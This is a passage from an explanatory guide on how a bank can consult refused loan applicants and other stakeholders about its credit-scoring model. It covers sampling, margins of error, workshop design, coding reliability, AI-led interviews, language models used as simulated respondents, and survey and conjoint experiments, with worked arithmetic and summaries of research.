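The team's own background also affects the map. A lending team of salaried homeowners may struggle to imagine what a refusal means to someone who rents and works irregular hours. In one workbook exercise, a team draws a hot air balloon, labels the hot air with whatever strengthens its view of the project and the sandbags with whatever limits that view, then lists the viewpoints it lacks. The Ministry of Justice booklet adds that nobody has to disclose personal details, which is sensible if some of the team have been in debt themselves. Recruiting a more varied team helps only up to a point. The workbook warns that colleagues from marginalised groups are unlikely to have much effect if they hold only junior posts.

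A team can't list a group that nobody in the room has thought of, so the bank should show its draft map to debt advisers, read its complaints, compare the map with its records of who applied, and ask every interviewee whom else it should talk to. It could easily miss what Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, call secondary stakeholders, people who influence AI systems and feel their effects but have no direct relationship with them. For the bank, these seem to include former borrowers whose repayment records it uses to train the model.

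### Four ways of choosing participants

Once it has a map, the bank must choose individuals. The right method depends on what it wants to be able to say afterwards.

Purposive sampling means choosing people for their particular experience. Ajmani and colleagues used a screening survey to choose 12 interviewees, three from each of four roles: researchers, developers, activists and data workers. A sample like this can reveal unexpected problems and the reasons behind people's objections, but not how common those objections are. If nine of 12 refused applicants dislike the use of postcodes, the bank has learned that the objection exists and deserves attention, but it can't conclude that 75% of all refused applicants share it.

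With quotas, the bank sets a target number for each group, often in proportion to the population, and recruits until it meets every target. Quotas are quick and prevent obvious imbalances, but within each group the bank gets whoever is easiest to reach. An online sample can match the population on age and sex and still contain hardly anyone without a reliable internet connection. Quota samples can support rough comparisons between groups, as long as the people who are easy to reach think much like those who are not.

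Random selection gives everyone on a list a known chance of being chosen, which justifies calculating a margin of error. Citizens' juries also use it, for somewhat different reasons. The bank already holds a list of everyone it refused, which is an unusual advantage, but it must check that data protection law allows it to contact them. The list omits affected non-users and people who never applied because they expected a refusal. If only one in ten people replies, the sample may also lean towards those who are angriest or have the most free time.

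Recruiting through community organisations can reach some of the people the list omits. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 participatory AI projects and found that this was the most common route. The organisations can vouch for a bank that people distrust, but they also choose whom to approach, and people who seek help from a debt charity probably differ from those who cope alone. This route is therefore good for hearing from people in difficulty, but poor for estimating what percentage of customers hold a given view.

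Kim and colleagues also interviewed five researchers, all of whom relied heavily on personal networks. One also made cold calls, because staying within that network meant "talking to the same people with the same interests". Another had left out a group because getting the necessary approvals might have added years to the project, but now thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. Such a sample can help uncover problems, but it can't show how common they are. The 37 projects mostly recruited people who would use a system or who had produced its data. In lending, the user of a scoring model is often the loan officer, so a bank that copied this pattern could run a participatory project without consulting any applicants.

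### Sample sizes, oversampling and reweighting

The bank promised in its purpose statement not to use postcodes if most participants objected. Suppose it also wants to know whether most recent arrivals to the country object, and that they make up 5% of applicants. A random sample of 1,000 applicants would contain about 50 of them. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

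where p is the share of people who give an answer and n is the number asked. The margin is widest when p is 0.5. For 50 people, it comes to 1.96 × √(0.25 / 50), or about 14 percentage points either way. If half of the 50 object, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from 36% to 64%, so the bank wouldn't know whether it had a majority. With 200 people, the margin falls to about 7 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

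An ordinary random sample would need 4,000 applicants to include 200 recent arrivals. Oversampling is cheaper because the bank surveys only 1,000 people, with 200 chosen at random from recent arrivals and 800 from other applicants. Recent arrivals then make up 20% of the sample but only 5% of all applicants, so the bank has to reweight the answers when it calculates a figure for all applicants. Each answer from a recent arrival counts as 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25 of a person, and each answer from anyone else as 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19.

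Suppose 70% of recent arrivals and 40% of other applicants object to postcodes. The unweighted figure is 0.20 × 70 + 0.80 × 40 = 46%. The reweighted figure is 0.05 × 70 + 0.95 × 40 = 41.5%, which is the better estimate for applicants as a whole. Reweighting raises the margin of error on the overall figure only slightly, from about 3.1 points to 3.3.

Reweighting also reduces recent arrivals to 5% of the total, so even if all of them changed their minds, the overall figure would move by at most five points. The bank should therefore publish the 70% for recent arrivals separately. If it reports only the overall 41.5%, it will conclude that most applicants accept the use of postcodes and omit that most recent arrivals don't.

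These margins of error cover only chance differences between random samples. They don't account for errors caused by confusing questions or people who never reply, and they don't strictly apply to quota samples or volunteers.

### Payment, access and repeated requests

People who can't afford to lose an evening's wages are unlikely to join an unpaid panel, and many of them are people the bank needs to hear from. Ajmani and colleagues paid their interviewees $25 in gift cards for about an hour, and Kim and colleagues paid $50. One researcher Kim and colleagues interviewed pointed out that partner organisations also need money for staff and coordination. The bank should also check whether a payment could reduce a participant's welfare benefits.

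Some organisations refuse payment. BSR's *Conducting Stakeholder Engagement* (2025), a guide from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, reports that many civil society groups feel a company's money would compromise their independence. It suggests offering something else, such as useful information. Some groups also refuse on principle to sign nondisclosure agreements, because a broad one could stop them campaigning on the same issue. A bank that requires every participant to sign one may lose its best-informed critics.

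Whether people can take part depends partly on practical help, such as the childcare, transport and convenient location that the Turing workbook lists. It also depends on the method. The workbook notes that online surveys miss people without internet access and phone interviews miss people who seldom use a phone, while letters reach people offline but slowly. Offering several methods costs more, but a bank that uses only its app will mostly hear from customers who are comfortable with apps.

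Even an offer of money can put people off. One of the researchers told Kim and colleagues that an unexpected call offering payment can look like "weird marketing research". Someone who has just been refused a loan might think such a call from the bank was a scam. A letter that the applicant can verify, or an introduction from a debt adviser, would probably work better.

The same communities and charities also receive repeated requests. BSR calls this stakeholder fatigue and recommends that companies track whom they contact, so that separate teams don't approach the same people. Past experience can also make people wary. A researcher told Kim and colleagues that "you're always working in the wake of" whatever the university had previously done to a community. Three of the five researchers said that nonprofits were no longer using the algorithms built for them, although some had gained in other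 ways, such as through funding or better data collection.

Kim and colleagues recommend longer relationships, which would let the bank build on what people have already told it. But a bank that keeps returning to trusted partners will hear less from everyone else, so it could keep a standing relationship with a few organisations and recruit new participants for each decision. The study is only a modest guide to what communities want, because the team interviewed researchers it already knew and nobody from a community group took part.

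### Whether other people can speak for those affected

Because recruitment is expensive, a bank may wonder whether someone else could answer for refused applicants. BSR notes that the UN's principles on business and human rights allow companies to consult independent experts, civil society organisations and human rights defenders when they can't consult affected people directly. The best recent evidence on how well outsiders understand the people affected comes from research on welfare claimants. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports surveys of 3,249 people across three studies in the US and UK.

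In the first two studies, participants considered an AI program that would decide welfare claims faster than a public servant but wrongly reject more of them. They rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). About half answered for themselves, and the others tried to answer as a member of the other group would. The UK study concerned Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. Its participants earned an extra 3p for each guess within five points of the other group's average.

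| | US study, February 2022 | UK study, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 |
| Share claiming benefits | 20% | 48% |
| Claimants' willingness to let AI decide, compared with non-claimants' | 5.9 points lower | 5.7 points lower |
| Non-claimants' guesses about claimants | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
| Claimants' guesses about non-claimants | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low (not significant) |

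Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI, even with a small financial incentive of 3p. Knowing a claimant, having claimed other benefits in the past, or expecting to claim soon made no detectable difference to their accuracy. This suggests that a bank may not learn what customers in financial difficulty think by relying on a colleague who once had money trouble.

Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025), a press release about the research, describes the error as overestimating claimants' trust in AI. The studies measured willingness to let an AI program decide instead of a public servant, which is narrower than trust in AI. The release also says that a right of appeal slightly increased trust, whereas Dong and colleagues found no significant effect on people's preferences.

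They also conclude that claimants understand non-claimants better than the reverse, but the evidence for this is weaker, and the difference is clear only in the UK study. In the first study, both groups guessed wrongly by similar amounts, and the claimants' figure was imprecise because there were few of them. The third study, in December 2024, asked 800 Americans, half of them claimants, to choose between pairs of AI programs that differed in speed and accuracy. Claimants cared about half as much about speed as non-claimants did. Each group misjudged how much the other cared about accuracy by about eight percentage points, but claimants were better at judging how much non-claimants cared about speed.

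The gaps are also small, at around six points on a 100-point scale, and every participant came from Prolific, a paid research platform. Claimants who answer online surveys may be better placed than those who don't. Still, non-claimants erred towards accepting the technology in both of the first two studies. Bank staff guessing on behalf of refused applicants might make the same mistake, but the studies didn't test them or professional advocates. A debt adviser who has seen hundreds of refusals probably knows more than a member of the public who knows one claimant, and can describe patterns that no single applicant would notice. But the adviser sees only people who sought advice, so the bank should treat the adviser's testimony as an addition to applicants' own.

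### Language models as stand-ins for respondents

Some researchers and companies now use large language models in place of survey respondents. They give a model details about a person, such as age, sex and politics, and have it answer as that person would. This "silicon sampling" is fast and cheap, and it avoids the fatigue people feel when they are consulted repeatedly.

The case for synthetic users rests on some impressive matches with human data. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users* (2026) cites Argyle and colleagues (2023), who gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in an American election survey and obtained correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with human answers. Horton (2023) found that models broadly reproduced the results of several classic experiments, including some on fairness. In Brand and colleagues' (2025) study of laptop purchases, GPT-3.5's estimates of what people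 would pay for storage and memory were 64% to 90% of the human figures. These studies used early models, and current ones are far more capable.

A more capable model may still be inaccurate about a particular group. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites work by Bisbee and colleagues showing that simulated answers can misrepresent how opinions vary across a population and within subgroups. It also cites work in which answers changed with the order and labelling of the options. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), which simulates a survey of Singaporeans, cites a 2026 study by Tan and colleagues that found simulation more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. A bank would have the same problem if its simulation worked well for typical customers but badly for the applicants the bank knows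 least about.

Simulated people may be unrealistic even when their answers to each question match the human percentages. Suppose half of real applicants reject the use of postcodes and a mostly different half reject the use of spending records. A model could reproduce both percentages by inventing a group in which half reject both uses and half accept both. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested for this failure by measuring how far each human respondent's full set of answers was from the nearest simulated set. On two American social surveys, all six language models left some human respondents without a close match. In the main tests, the models did worse than a crude method that drew each answer separately from the human percentages.

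That crude method needs human percentages as input, so the comparison does not prove that simulation is worse than having no data. But it does suggest that a bank shouldn't use simulated applicants to learn which objections go together or what kind of person holds them. Simulated applicants may be useful for testing a questionnaire before real people see it. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users* makes trust in a simulation depend on human evidence about the specific population being simulated. To get that evidence for refused applicants, the bank would have to ask some of them.

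## Running interviews and workshops

Once the bank has found refused applicants willing to talk, it must decide whether to meet them one at a time or in a group, because the setting affects what they will say. A woman who fell behind on her rent after a divorce might explain this to one interviewer but leave it out in front of nine strangers.

### Interviews, focus groups and workshops

Partnership on AI's *Developers and Deployers New to Public Engagement* distinguishes three formats. In individual interviews, each person answers similar questions; in focus groups, people discuss a subject together; and participatory workshops add activities to the discussion. The paper gives no rule for choosing among them, but readers can infer one from their strengths.

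Interviews work well for learning about private experiences and about processes that nobody fully understands. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2025), in *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow*, interviewed two recruiters and a developer about a hiring process that combined automated matching with human decisions. Each person knew only part of it. Two interviewers independently sketched how information moved through the process, and the team then merged the sketches and checked them step by step. At the bank, such interviews could reveal that loan officers think the model makes the decisions, while the data scientists think the loan officers do.

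People in a focus group react to one another, so an applicant may recognise her own refusal in somebody else's story. This also means their answers are not independent, so a focus group is a poor way to count opinions. A workshop takes the most preparation and makes sense when participants have something to produce or choose, such as a new refusal letter or a list of warning signs for the model.

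Staff and customers usually need separate sessions first. Applicants might not criticise a refusal in front of the people who could refuse them again, and junior staff might not admit to customers that they can't explain the model. *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025), a study of health chatbots in Latin America, separated laypeople from professionals partly because perceived differences in power could affect the conversation. The workshops lasted five hours, including almost two hours of coffee and lunch, which the researchers considered important for building trust.

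*Ohhh, He's the Boss!* (2025) deliberately brought software developers, designers and users together to observe the power dynamics among them. But the bank wants to hear applicants' views, and staff may talk over them in a mixed group. The bank could hold a joint session later, once each group has written down its own position.

### A workshop sequence

The plan below is for a two-hour workshop with about ten refused applicants. The times are only a guide.

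| Minutes | Activity | Question to participants |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Explain the decision | What is still unclear? |
| 10 | Write first reactions privately | What, if anything, stands out to you about this plan? |
| 30 | Discuss two or three cases | What should the bank do here, and why? |
| 10 | Break | |
| 20 | Discuss gains and losses | Who, if anyone, would be better off? Who, if anyone, would be worse off? |
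| 20 | Choose evidence | In a year, what would you look at to judge how this had gone? |
| 15 | Record dissent | What on this list, if anything, would you change or disagree with? |

The explanation should avoid technical terms: "A computer program estimates how likely you are to repay, by comparing your details with those of earlier borrowers. We have not decided whether it may use your postcode." In *We Are the Dirty Hands* (2026), facilitators of workshops with professional caregivers found that design jargon took so long to explain that they had to change the activities. If the bank might still decide against a new model, the explanation should say so. *When no one shows up (at first)* (2025) describes a workshop that raised "Question Zero", whether an AI system is necessary in that setting at all.

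Participants write their first reactions on cards before anyone speaks, and the facilitator collects the cards. This provides a record of what people thought before they heard the most confident person in the room.

The cases make general opinions specific. In one case, two applicants have the same income and repayment record, but one lives in a postcode where earlier borrowers missed more payments, and the model refuses her a loan. In another, an applicant has almost no credit history, and the model approves him only because of his postcode. Participants need both cases, because a set that only made postcodes look bad would be a leading question. The facilitator can then change one detail, such as offering the refused applicant a smaller loan, and ask whether that changes anyone's answer. If participants were choosing a fairness metric, the session would also need time for teaching.

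When participants discuss evidence, the facilitator should ask what would count as failure as well as success. A participant who says the new model should be "more open" might explain that it has failed if applicants still phone the bank to ask why they were refused, which the bank can measure by counting those calls.

The note-taker should record dissent separately, writing down the minority view, the reason for it and how many people hold it, then reading it back to them. The credit risk committee learns much more from "Eight accepted a review by staff within 14 days. Two wanted it before the refusal is sent, because a refusal can make someone lose a flat" than from "most participants supported a review".

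### Questions that don't suggest an answer

A leading question contains the answer the questioner expects. Such questions are easy to write by accident and can favour the applicant as well as the bank.

| Leading | Open |
|---|---|
| How unfair did the refusal seem to you? | What happened after you heard the decision? |
| Are you comfortable with postcodes if they keep rates low? | What do you think about the bank using postcodes? |
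| Would you want a real person to check a refusal? | What, if anything, should happen after a refusal? |

*Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) offers some of the clearest rules for interviewers, in a prompt for an AI interviewer that draws on sociologists' advice. The interviewer must ask one question at a time and never suggest a possible answer, "not even a broad theme". It should ask about particular events, because general questions tend to get general answers. The prompt's example follow-ups include "Can you offer an example?" and "Why is this important to you?"

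An interviewer also needs to check what people mean. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* gives the opening "Just to confirm, did you mean …?", which can lead the applicant if the interviewer completes it with her own interpretation. It is safer to repeat the applicant's words and ask what she meant by them.

### The Kiva workshops

For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues ran workshops of this kind at Kiva, a US nonprofit that arranges small loans for people with little access to credit. Individuals lend through its website, usually $25 at a time, and local organisations support the borrowers. Kiva's algorithms recommend loans to lenders, and these recommendations affect which borrowers get noticed and funded.

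Nine Kiva employees from five departments took part. They had worked at or with Kiva for an average of five and a half years. Some built the systems, while others dealt mainly with lenders, donors or the local lending partners. The researchers divided them into three workshops of two to four people, held between December 2024 and June 2025. Each workshop had two one-hour sessions on Zoom. Participants wrote on shared slides and received $20.

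In the first session, participants described a time at work when they had worried whether something was fair, which produced an initial list of factors. They then designed search results for a new lender, about whom Kiva would have no data. In the second session, they added to the list and designed personalised emails recommending loans to an existing lender, so they also had to consider how to use the lender's history.

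Participants followed the same steps in both scenarios. They had to make the result as fair as possible for either borrowers or lenders. They listed every relevant factor, chose the three most important, weighed them against one another, and discussed how each choice would affect everyone involved. Then they described what the search page or email would look like.

The researchers finished by asking which fairness consideration would be the biggest "win" for lenders but the biggest "liability" for borrowers, and then reversed the question. These questions are useful because they are hard to answer without admitting that somebody loses. The researchers also asked what would indicate the highest level of fairness, a middling level and failure.

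Participants kept returning to trade-offs. A photograph helps a lender sympathise with a borrower, but one participant thought a large, smiling face would attract money for reasons unrelated to need. Some wanted Kiva to rotate loans so that each got a turn in a good position, as some farmers' markets do with stalls. Another participant worried about "playing God" by telling lenders what was fair. Personalised recommendations might keep lenders coming back, which would fund more loans, but they would also show lenders fewer loans unlike those they had chosen before.

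Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues turned these trade-offs into proposed indicators:

| Kind of fairness | Trade-offs | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Interactional | Emotional appeal against bias; context against overload | Borrowers' characteristics, such as age and gender; features of photos, such as the emotion they convey; depth and quality of the information lenders get |
| Procedural | Steering lenders against leaving them to choose; a broad against a personalised selection | Loan characteristics, such as time remaining; share of users who search and share who rely on recommendations; users' views of the algorithmic tools |
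| Outcome | Measured results against people's perceptions | Risk to the lender against impact on the borrower; feedback on whether people feel the results are fair |

Participants in every workshop agreed on three indicators. The most popular were lender conversion (which one participant used to mean how many lenders come back) and the funding rates of loans about to expire or nearly funded. Participants found it much harder to combine indicators into one judgement, because nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others.

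Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues intend the indicators to help staff discuss fairness. The indicator "features of photos" identifies something to record but not the level at which Kiva should worry. A dashboard to display the indicators is still future work, so the study can't show whether they would make recommendations fairer.

No lenders, borrowers or lending partners took part. The researchers had no access to lenders' details for privacy reasons, and they expected logistical, linguistic and ethical difficulties in reaching borrowers around the world. Employees spoke for all of these groups, and I think this affected the results. For example, lender conversion is a measure of Kiva's growth. Participants argued that returning lenders bring in money for more borrowers, which is plausible, but conversion could rise while the same borrowers remained unfunded. Borrowers whose loans had expired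 without enough lenders might have suggested a different measure.

### From transcripts to findings

The Kiva workshops produced six hours of recordings and 126 slides. Analysts usually code such material, which means labelling each passage by what it is about. If an applicant says "I can't help where I live", they might code the remark as "no control over postcode". They then group related codes into themes.

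At Kiva, the first author coded the transcripts without a fixed list and discussed the codes with the team. After themes had emerged, the researchers organised them under interactional, procedural and outcome fairness, categories from existing theory. This order makes analysts less likely to find only what they were looking for. But one person did most of the coding, and someone else might have noticed different things.

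A second coder who labels the same passages independently can test this. Simple percentages of agreement are misleading when a code is rare, so researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two people read 100 passages and each marks five as objections to postcodes, but they have only two marked passages in common. They agree on 94 passages and disagree on six. Pairing their labels at random would produce about 9.55 disagreements on average, so alpha is 1 − 6/9.55, or 0.37. Despite 94% agreement, this is well below 0.667, the conventional minimum for even tentative conclusions. The coders need to discuss the six passages, rewrite the code's definition and try again on new passages.

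High agreement between two coders means that they applied a code in the same way, but they may share a blind spot. For example, two bank employees might both code "I gave up after the second form" as impatience. At least one coder should therefore come from outside the team that built the model.

Next, the analysts should look for contrary cases, people who don't fit the emerging conclusion. If the bank thinks applicants reject postcodes because they can't control where they live, it should search for anyone who accepted postcodes, or who rejected them for another reason. It might find that several people who accepted postcodes also considered age fair, although nobody controls their age either. The bank would then have to narrow or drop its explanation. Without this search, analysts tend to collect quotations that support their first idea.

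Finally, the bank should ask participants whether it has understood them. The Kiva facilitator did part of this during the sessions by taking notes for people who preferred to talk and checking the main points with them. Those checks couldn't cover the conclusions the researchers drew later, so the bank could also send each participant a page of draft conclusions and ask what is wrong or missing. Participants shouldn't have a veto, since one person may reject a conclusion that describes the others accurately, but the bank should report any disagreement.

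### Recognising and fixing a bad session

The easiest way to tell that senior staff are dominating a session is to watch the other participants. They glance at the manager before answering, or drop an objection once she has spoken. The best remedy is to hold a session without her. If she has to attend, she should speak last, after everyone has handed in written views. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) put managers and workers in the same workshops and explicitly encouraged workers to challenge the managers' ideas. This probably helps, but less when the manager also decides the worker's pay.

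Participants can hold power for reasons other than seniority. *Voice to Vision* (2025) reports that younger participants' ease with technology gave them an advantage in digital design activities. The researchers responded by repeatedly revisiting the discussion norms and asking participants to hold one another to them.

Often, no one notices that a facilitator is leading participants until they review the recording. The facilitator praises some answers and not others, or softens "it's discrimination" to "some concerns about consistency". Sometimes she offers an example and half the room then repeats it. The remedy is to choose a facilitator with no stake in the model, script the main questions and have another person observe. In the company workshop in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), for example, a researcher explained the legal requirements, while an external co-facilitator supported the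 groups and took independent notes. Facilitators can also let participants explore ideas without immediate intervention, as *We Are the Dirty Hands* recommends. Analysts should give less weight to answers that followed leading questions.

False agreement can come from silence or from vague words. If six of ten people wrote on their cards that using postcodes was unacceptable, and an hour later nobody objects, the six may have changed their minds or just given up. The facilitator should ask for a second private answer and the reason for any change. People can also all agree that the bank should use postcodes "proportionately" but mean different things by it, so the facilitator should return to the refused applicant in the first case and ask whether refusing her was proportionate.

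### Interviews conducted by AI

Interviews are expensive, so organisations have started using language models to conduct them. An AI interviewer follows a guide, asks questions by text or voice, and generates follow-up questions based on the answers. It collects the views of real people, not simulated respondents.

Geiecke and Jaravel compared AI interviewers with four human interviewers, who were doctoral students or recent graduates. Eight sociology PhD students graded the transcripts without being told which interviewer had conducted each interview. They gave each transcript two grades from 1 (the worst human expert) to 5 (the best), one relative to what an expert could have achieved by text chat and the other relative to a face-to-face interview by an expert.

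| Interview | Against an expert by text chat | Against an expert face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Human, text chat | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| AI, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| AI, text chat | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Each average comes from only 15 to 17 grades, so the gap between face-to-face human interviewers and AI interviewers using voice could easily be due to chance. The graders also read transcripts, so they could not hear whether anyone sounded at ease. Still, the AI interviewers scored close to these human ones, and they ran on a 2024 or 2025 version of GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed.

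*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment comparing 20 AI-led text interviews with 21 led by trained non-experts. The participants were university students discussing times they had needed academic help. The AI interviewer asked an average of 31 questions, against 14 for the humans, and collected 65% more text, largely because it needed three seconds to write a question and the humans needed 39. Two coders scored how specific the answers were, from 1 to 5. The AI interviews averaged 3.6 and the human ones 3.8. This difference was not significant, but with so few interviews the true human advantage could be as large as 0.7 points. Five of the 20 people in the AI group skipped a total of 22 questions, while nobody in the human group skipped any. They may have found it easier to refuse a machine, or grown tired of its questions.

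In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested five AI interviewers on 450 people. In the interviews that participants rated worst, the most common failure was asking the same thing again. One participant complained of hearing a question for the sixth time.

Their findings on discomfort matter more for a lender. People reluctant to disclose things disliked discussing sensitive subjects such as discrimination in detail, but instead of telling the interviewer, they often reported the question or left a note in the survey afterwards. Simulated participants tended to object openly, which prompted the interviewer to move on. A bank that tested its AI interviewer only on simulated applicants could therefore miss the discomfort it caused real ones.

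Some people find a machine easier to talk to than a person. When Geiecke and Jaravel interviewed 422 French voters before the 2024 legislative election, a recurring reason for preferring the AI was that it did not judge. Someone ashamed of a debt might feel the same. But one participant in *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026) called it "very impolite and disrespectful" for an AI to question a human at all. It is therefore sensible to let applicants choose between an AI and a human interviewer.

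A larger German study also supports giving people a choice of format. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,039 people to discuss migration with an AI by voice, by text or in whichever format they preferred. Dropouts were concentrated among people assigned to voice. Those who finished rated the interview at least as highly as an ordinary survey on most measures, but these ratings leave out people who disliked it enough to quit. Many would still prefer an ordinary survey next time, especially those who had typed. Typed answers also became shorter after about ten exchanges. The researchers could not match about a quarter of participants' interviews to their survey answers because people had to enter an ID number by hand, and they ended up with 571 complete cases.

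The interviews did show differences that a rating scale would have missed. Supporters of two German parties, the SPD and the FDP, gave fairly similar scores on whether to restrict immigration, but social cohesion took up 19% of what SPD supporters said about the issue and only 9% of what FDP supporters said. Two groups of applicants could likewise give postcodes the same low rating for different reasons, which call for different remedies.

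The bank should test each new version of the model on real people, even if it is more capable than the last. When Wuttke and colleagues tried the newly released GPT-5 with instructions they had written for GPT-4o, the interviews lost focus and included too many follow-ups, so they kept the older model. The bank should also limit the number of follow-ups, let people skip questions and end with a private comment box. It could run the model on its own servers, as Guven and colleagues did, to avoid sending applicants' accounts of their debts to another company.

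AI can also code the transcripts. Geiecke and Jaravel had a model judge whether each interview mentioned a given theme. Its labels correlated with human coders' labels 84% as strongly as the human coders' labels correlated with each other. That is good enough for a first pass through thousands of interviews, as long as people check a sample and read the unusual ones.

The largest example so far is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. In one week in December 2025, a version of its Claude model interviewed 80,508 people in 70 languages, and Claude also sorted the answers into categories. Anthropic acknowledges that everyone interviewed was an active Claude user and that the interviewer asked about hopes before concerns. Both may have made the answers more positive, and interviewing more users in the same way would not have corrected either problem.

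## Measuring customers' expectations with surveys and choice experiments

Suppose the bank's analysts labelled one theme from its interviews "nobody looked at my case". The bank can't learn from the interviews how many applicants feel this way, or how much a staff review would change their opinion. To find out, it needs to turn the theme into survey questions that people can answer.

### From an interview theme to a question

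The theme probably covers several complaints. One applicant thinks a person would have noticed a mistake in her records, while another wanted to explain a gap in his income. The bank needs a separate question for each complaint, because checking records and listening to explanations are different procedures, and it couldn't act on the answer to a single question about "human involvement".

A usable question describes one practice in one situation and requests one judgement. "Is it fair and transparent for banks to use AI without proper oversight?" requests two judgements, and the word "proper" suggests the answer. This version is better:

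> Sam applies to a bank for a £3,000 loan. A computer program estimates that Sam is unlikely to repay, and the bank refuses. No member of staff looks at the application. How fair or unfair is this to Sam?

Respondents answer from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair), or choose "don't know". The last sentence and the scale follow a question in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021), an experimental study of how people judge automated decisions at work.

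### Fair, acceptable, trusted, and what people would do

Surveys often treat four different things as one. The bank could separate them like this:

| What the bank wants to know | Question about Sam's refusal |
|---|---|
| Is it fair? | How fair or unfair is this to Sam? |
| Is it acceptable? | Should banks be allowed to do this, or not? |
| Do people trust it? | How much do you trust the program to judge correctly whether Sam would repay? |
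| What would people do? | If this happened to you, what, if anything, would you do next? |

A customer can give different answers to these questions without contradicting herself. She may think the refusal unfair but acceptable, because automated decisions keep loans cheap. She may trust the program's predictions and still object to its use of her postcode. She may object strongly but stay with the bank because nobody else will lend to her.

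In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked 1,193 Americans separately how fair, objective and trustworthy they found algorithms that help decide who gets a job interview or bail, and whether they supported using them. In the hiring experiment, participants rated an algorithm that favoured historically disadvantaged groups as less fair and less objective than one whose treatment of groups was left unstated, but the researchers found no significant difference in trust or support. A survey with only one of these questions could have been misleading.

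Combining questions into one score can hide such differences. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, averaged agreement with six statements, including that the process was fair to job-seekers and that it would lead to "great hiring decisions". People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest, which researchers usually take as a sign of a good scale. But a process can pick excellent employees and treat the people it rejects badly, so the bank should also report each answer separately. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) avoids some of this mixing in its consumer survey, *AI Consumer Research*, by reporting trust, concerns and reactions to specific financial uses under separate headings.

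What people say they would do is the weakest of the four measures. Where possible, the bank should observe what they do, for example by offering refused applicants a review and counting how many request one. The bank would still need to interpret a low count, because some applicants may not have understood the offer.

### Ratings, vignettes and conjoint experiments

The simplest format is a direct rating of a general practice, such as "banks using postcodes to decide who gets a loan". *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier research, lists several studies that measured fairness with a single five-point question. Direct ratings are cheap to run and the obvious way to count how many people object to something. However, respondents fill in missing details themselves, and they can demand low rates, instant decisions and a personal review all at once.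 People may also hide opinions they think others would disapprove of, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* points out.

A vignette supplies the details in a short case like Sam's. The bank writes two or more versions that differ in one detail and randomly assigns each respondent to one of them. Any difference between the groups' answers, beyond what chance would produce, then comes from that detail. Respondents see only one version, so they can't easily guess what the bank is testing. But the number of versions grows quickly as the bank tests more details, and three yes-or-no details already make eight.

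In a conjoint experiment, people choose between packages of features. The computer picks the features at random, so each respondent sees different pairs, typically about five of them. One pair might look like this:

| | Package A | Package B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses postcodes | No | Yes |
| Staff review of refusals | None | Within 14 days |
| Time to a decision | Two days | Ten minutes |
| Total cost of borrowing £3,000 | £390 | £330 |

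The cost is in pounds because, in another experiment, the FCA found that people understood the annual percentage rate poorly but still relied on it to judge which credit product was cheaper.

Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, explain a simple way to analyse the results. To learn about reviews, the bank takes every pair in which one package offers a 14-day review and the other offers none, and calculates how often people chose the package with the review. Clayton and colleagues call this share a marginal mean. If it is 62%, and the share for a two-day review against none is 70%, the faster review raises the share by eight percentage points. That difference is an "average marginal component effect", which averages over all the other features in the packages.

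A conjoint experiment can therefore estimate the effects of many features with far fewer people than separate vignettes would need, and it makes respondents face trade-offs. But its results are easy to mistake for votes. Suppose packages differ only in whether the bank uses postcodes and whether it offers reviews. Sixty per cent of people prefer that the bank not use postcodes, but they care more about getting a review. The other 40% want it to use postcodes because they expect cheaper loans, and they care about this more than reviews.

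In half of the pairs where only one package uses postcodes, the packages are the same on reviews, so the 60% choose the postcode-free one. In the other half, they choose whichever package has the review, which is postcode-free half the time. The 60% therefore choose the postcode-free package in 75% of these pairs, while the 40% never choose it. Postcode-free packages get 0.60 × 75% = 45% of the choices, even though 60% of people would prefer them if everything else were equal.

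The hypothetical bank promised not to use postcodes if most participants objected. It has to ask them directly whether they object, because a conjoint experiment can't settle that. A conjoint experiment could answer other questions, such as how much more people would pay to keep their postcode out of the decision.

### A vignette test of human review

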